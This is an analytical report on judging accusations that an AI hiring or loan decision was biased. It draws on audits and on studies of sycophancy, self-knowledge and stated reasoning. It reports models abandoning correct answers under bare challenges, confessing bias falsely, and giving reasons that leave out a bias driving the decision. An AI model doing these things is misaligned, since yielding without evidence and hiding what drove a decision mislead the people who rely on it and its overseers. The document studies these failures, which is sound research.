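A model's training cutoff only partly shows whether a published finding could have influenced the model. The hiring audit appeared in June 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have learned the published results in pre-training. OpenAI could still have used similar tests in post-training.

When these considerations point to a low fraction, a small new test often provides more evidence than a large old one. Iacono recommends choosing a limited set of cases in advance, such as borderline ones, and rerunning them on the successor, though nobody has established how well such small tests predict a full repeat. About 4% of pairs split in the audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. At that rate, 1,000 new pairs would yield about 40 split pairs, more than ten times as much evidence about GPT-4o mini as the entire audit of GPT-3.5-turbo provided.

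## Judging an accusation about a particular answer

A new test of a present model shows how it tends to treat groups of people, but users usually complain about a single answer. Suppose a hiring tool rejects a Black applicant, who replies that the decision was racist. That could mean three things:

1. Language models in general are biased.
2. This model is biased.
3. This answer was biased, so the tool would have accepted the same applicant under a White-sounding name.

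An average bias across language models is weak evidence about the model an employer uses, because models differ so much that the employer's may favor the opposite group. Even if that model has a proven gap, this is weak evidence that it treated a particular applicant unfairly, since most of its decisions would be the same under either name. Nor does one wronged Black applicant show that the model is biased against Black applicants overall, since it may wrong as many White ones.

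### From an average gap to one applicant

The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues shows a large gap between the second claim and the third. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. It made the same decision for both applicants in the other 94%. A Black applicant picked at random therefore had a 4% chance of being rejected when the paired White applicant was accepted.

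But people complain after a rejection, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected few applicants. Its overall acceptance rate was 91% and its gap 2.12 points, so the rate for Black applicants was about 91 − 1.06 = 89.9%. That leaves about 2,417 rejected Black applicants, and

953 ÷ 2,417 = 39%

of them had a White twin whom the model accepted. (Because 91% is a rounded figure, the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 41%.) The same calculation for other models gives very different results.

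| Model | White minus Black (points) | Rejected Black applicants with an accepted White twin | Rejected White applicants with an accepted Black twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 39% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | 11% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | 17% | 17% |

Llama 3.1 8B has a larger gap than GPT-3.5-turbo, yet only 15% of the White applicants it rejected were accepted when the same application carried the other name. The model rejected more than half of all applicants, and most of those were rejected under both names. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular rejection depended on the name, unless we also know how often the model rejects applicants.

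An accepted twin does not prove racial bias either. GPT-5.4 mini has no measurable racial gap, but it gave the two applicants different decisions in 1,775 pairs, favouring one race in 871 and the other in 904. Particular names may have effects unrelated to race, and tiny differences in calculation may tip close decisions. If such effects split GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs equally in both directions, they would account for 443 of the 953 cases. The remaining 510 are 21% of the Black applicants it rejected. The share due to race could be higher if the model favoured Black applicants for some jobs and White applicants for others because of their race.

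### What the accusation adds

The accusation is itself a piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

odds after the accusation = odds before it × (probability of the accusation if the answer was biased ÷ probability of the accusation if it was not).

The odds are the probability that the answer was biased divided by the probability that it was not. If 5% of a tool's rejections are biased, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

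Suppose an applicant points out that the tool called her two-year career break a serious concern, but called the same break in her brother's application understandable. If applicants make such a complaint after 40% of biased rejections and 2% of unbiased ones, the complaint is 20 times as likely when the rejection is biased. It raises the odds of bias from 1:19 to 20:19, or from a probability of 5% to 51%. Now suppose another applicant calls every rejection biased. This applicant would complain whether or not the rejection was biased, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%.

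These percentages are invented, but the rule has consequences that don't depend on them. Repeating an accusation more angrily adds almost no evidence that it is true. If an audit was already used to set the 5%, citing it again would count the same evidence twice.

### Yielding without new reasons

A model that followed Bayes' rule would respond to details and ignore insistence. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open-weight models multiple-choice questions and answered every reply with a bare challenge, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed a long reply, Qwen3 4B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Since 66% of its first answers were correct, the challenge raised its accuracy by 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 = 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut the replies off after 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its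 wrong answers, and its accuracy did not improve.

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below c ÷ (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and k is the share of correct answers it abandons. For Qwen3 4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%. If the same rates applied to accusations of bias, and 95% of the accused answers were unbiased, every hundred accusations would spoil about 13 unbiased answers and correct about 2 biased ones.

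Whether a challenge leads a model to correct a wrong answer may also depend on the kind of question. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. The study used short factual answers, where a longer reply may help less than it does on a problem the model can work through.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, by running about 760,000 replays of short conversations with and without the user's objection. On moral questions, which models gave way depended on whether the user stated a contrary opinion or only challenged the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases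 were 13 and 22 points, respectively. The rate for Claude Opus 5 barely changed.

Arithmetic problems showed whether a changed answer was an improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated when challenged, and 85% to 94% of the recalculated replies ended with the correct answer, depending on the wording of the challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user asserted the opposite answer, Haiku abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

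On the moral questions, the effect of an objection was also almost 40 points larger where a model's answers varied from run to run than where they never did. Hiring decisions that depend on a name are usually close calls too. An accusation is therefore most likely to reverse an answer in the cases where bias is plausible, whether or not the answer was biased. Neither Lee nor Huang and Zhang challenged models with an accusation of bias, so the rates for such accusations could be higher or lower.

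### What a confession is worth

A model's admission of bias is evidence of bias only if the model is more likely to admit bias after a biased answer than after a fair one. OLMo 2 7B opened 80% of its replies to Lee's challenge with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers, so such a concession from that model is almost no evidence of bias.

*Chatbot apologies* (2025) reports a conversation in which Gemini described a surgeon as a "tall, lean man". When the user asked why it assumed the surgeon was a man, Gemini replied, "It was a subconscious bias on my part." The description may well have followed a stereotype, but finding out would require asking Gemini to describe a surgeon many times and counting how often the surgeon is a man.

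In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They measured 12 models and configurations in nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, giving way under pressure, lying and other behaviour. The table shows how well four kinds of prediction correlated with what a model did.

| Basis of the prediction | Demographic bias | All nine evaluations |
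|---|---|---|
| The model's account of itself | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| The same, after it saw the exact test questions | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Its account of AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The models thus seem to describe how AI systems usually behave and show little special knowledge of themselves. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at this than smaller models, though the data could not rule out a small advantage. An audit of comparable models is better evidence about a model than its statements about itself.

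Across the harmful behaviours, models gave themselves rates about 15 percentage points lower than those they gave AI agents in general. They did not favour themselves in this way in the test of demographic bias, so there is no basis for assuming that models systematically deny such bias. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a similarly weak correlation (0.09) between models' questionnaire answers and 151 people's ratings of the models' behaviour. The questionnaire covered habits such as unnecessary refusals and disclaimers.

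The wording of the question can also determine the model's reply. According to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models tend to answer "no" in English, whether that means agreement or disagreement. A model may therefore answer "no" to both "Was that answer biased?" and "Was that answer fair?", denying bias in the first case and admitting it in the second. Huang and Zhang found that pressure from the user often strengthened this tendency.

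### Which model gave the answer

A model would need information about its own version to decide whether an old finding applies to it. Chat apps usually supply this in the system prompt, the instructions that the app places before the conversation. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces a July prompt that identifies the model as Claude Opus 5. According to that prompt, users can switch models mid-conversation, and the app may redirect some questions from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5. The model that receives the accusation may therefore not have written the answer.

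Anthropic's *System prompts* states that these prompts do not apply to the API, so a hiring tool built on the API has to give the model its version. Otherwise, the model may be unable to identify it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that models in chat apps may have more information about their origins than models reached through an API.

An outsider can identify a model from its behaviour, without relying on its description of itself. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a test that compares a model's one-word answers, such as the name of a fruit, with the usual answers of 94 models. Forty answers were enough to identify the model correctly 92.5% of the time.

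A change in the knowledge cutoff that a model reports can warn that the model itself has changed, although the reported cutoff is not a reliable sign of its version. Claude Sonnet 5 normally gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but on six days in September it gave August 2026. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that its political judgments and the length of its comments shifted on the same days. Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

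### Answering again with the name swapped

Christian and Mazor (2026) point out in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that we can rerun a language model's decision with a different name on the résumé, which we can never do with a human manager's. Bias in a single case is therefore measurable, but how we measure it matters a great deal.

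Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answers with those it gave when the prompt left out race and gender. They measured the difference as a change in log-odds, where log-odds are ln(p(yes) ÷ p(no)). A change of 3.85 would move a probability from 50% to 98%.

| Prompt to GPT-4.1 | Average distance from its blind answer |
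|---|---|
| Race and gender stated, no further instruction | 3.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Case restated without race and gender in the same conversation | 7.25 |
| Instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 |

Every attempt to forget moved the answers further from the blind ones. Some of the distance may come from wording, because the blind versions also replaced "he" and "she" with "they". But the rewritten case used the same neutral wording and still gave a distance of 7.25, so the earlier part of the conversation must have affected the answer.

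No significant bias for or against any group remained when the original model was shown the decision of a fresh copy that had been given the case without race and gender. Both models mostly adopted the fresh copy's decision. The models were less reliable at removing race and gender themselves, and GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its attempts. A user can do the same by pasting the case, with the name changed, into a new chat with memory switched off.

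Asking for the swap in the original conversation is a poor substitute for asking in a new one, because the model can see its first answer. Huang and Zhang tested this with verdicts that a model gave in only a minority of runs. When the conversation already contained such a verdict, the model gave a different one about half as often as it would have in independent runs, and about 40% as often when the earlier verdict came with reasons. Models also tend to treat cases that differ only in the name equally when they see them together, so a swap in the same chat may make the original decision look fairer than it was.

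One fresh run is not enough either. Suppose a model accepts a résumé 30% of the time under the applicant's own name. Under another name, it accepts the résumé 30% of the time if it is unbiased and 60% of the time if it is biased. One acceptance under the other name is then twice as likely with the bias as without it, which raises a 5% probability of bias to only about 10%. One rejection lowers the 5% to 3%. Six acceptances in ten runs are (0.6 ÷ 0.3)⁶ × (0.4 ÷ 0.7)⁴ = 6.8 times as likely with the bias, which raises the 5% to 26%. In practice, the 30% is also unknown, so the résumé needs repeated runs under the applicant's own name as well.

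A model can give the same answer repeatedly under different prompts even when its probabilities differ. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an audit in which prompts designed to induce bias changed a model's probabilities but not the answer it selected.

Parties are harder to swap than names. If a user objects to a harsh critique of one party's tax plan, the model can critique the other party's plan, but the plans differ in content too. If the accusation also reveals the user's politics, that alone may change the second critique, as Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment suggests.

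### Reading the reasons

A user can also ask for the model's reasons or read the reasoning it wrote before deciding, but this may miss a bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, changing one feature of each application at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and an acceptable weakness for the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

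The study was designed to find biases that models rarely mention in their reasons, so it can't show how often models leave a bias out. The models did mention many other influences. A mention also doesn't prove that a feature affected the answer. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often commented on applicants' demographics, sometimes only to say they were irrelevant.

Reasons are more useful for comparing cases. If a tool rejects an applicant because their debts exceed 40% of income, an auditor can check whether it approved others above that limit. The applicant in the earlier example had this kind of evidence when she compared the two remarks about a career break.

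### False confessions and false denials

A model that responds to an accusation can make two mistakes. It can confess to a bias that only its predecessors had, or deny one that persists. If we know how harmful each mistake is, confessing is the better choice when the probability of bias exceeds

harm of a false confession ÷ (harm of a false confession + harm of a false denial).

If a false denial does three times as much harm as a false admission, the threshold for accepting the accusation is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%. GPT-3.5-turbo's 39% is above that threshold, but the 21% attributable to its racial gap is below it. Claude Haiku 4.5's 3% is far below it.

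The best argument for leaning towards confession is that applicants have little power to prove a bias. A rejected applicant sees one decision, while the employer can examine thousands. The reasons given for a decision may not reveal its cause, and a flat denial could prevent further investigation. Some biases also persist. All the race and gender effects that Arcuschin and colleagues list for their main tasks favour women or minorities, by 1.5 to 6 points, so a White man who complains about one of these models may be right. A false confession does little harm if it leads only to a second look at the decision.

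The best argument for leaning the other way is that a false confession can cause new unfairness. If Claude Haiku 4.5 told a rejected Black applicant that it favours White people, it would be describing GPT-3.5-turbo's bias, and a correction on that basis would widen its own gap, which runs in the opposite direction. Christian and Mazor give an example of such an overcorrection in a scholarship decision. GPT-4.1 favoured men, but when they told it to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by about three times as much. A tool that gives way under pressure also favours applicants who complain over equally qualified ones who don't.

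Training models never to give way would not solve the problem, because they also need to correct real mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a model's tendency to yield without new information can damage its ability to correct mistakes in response to evidence. Lee saw a similar trade-off after altering the internal activity of Qwen3 4B, which had to answer without reasoning. The model no longer abandoned any correct answers, but it corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, down from 13.8%. In its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic asks for "accountability without self-abasement, excessive apology, self-critique, or surrender". This is sensible advice on tone, but it assumes the model can tell whether it made a mistake.

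The evidence suggests that a recent model accused of bias in a particular answer should neither admit nor deny it until someone has checked that case. General audits seldom make it probable that any one answer was biased, and the model's own account adds almost no evidence. An employer could still reconsider its decisions fairly without an admission, by rerunning every borderline rejection several times in fresh conversations with names removed, whether or not the applicant complained.
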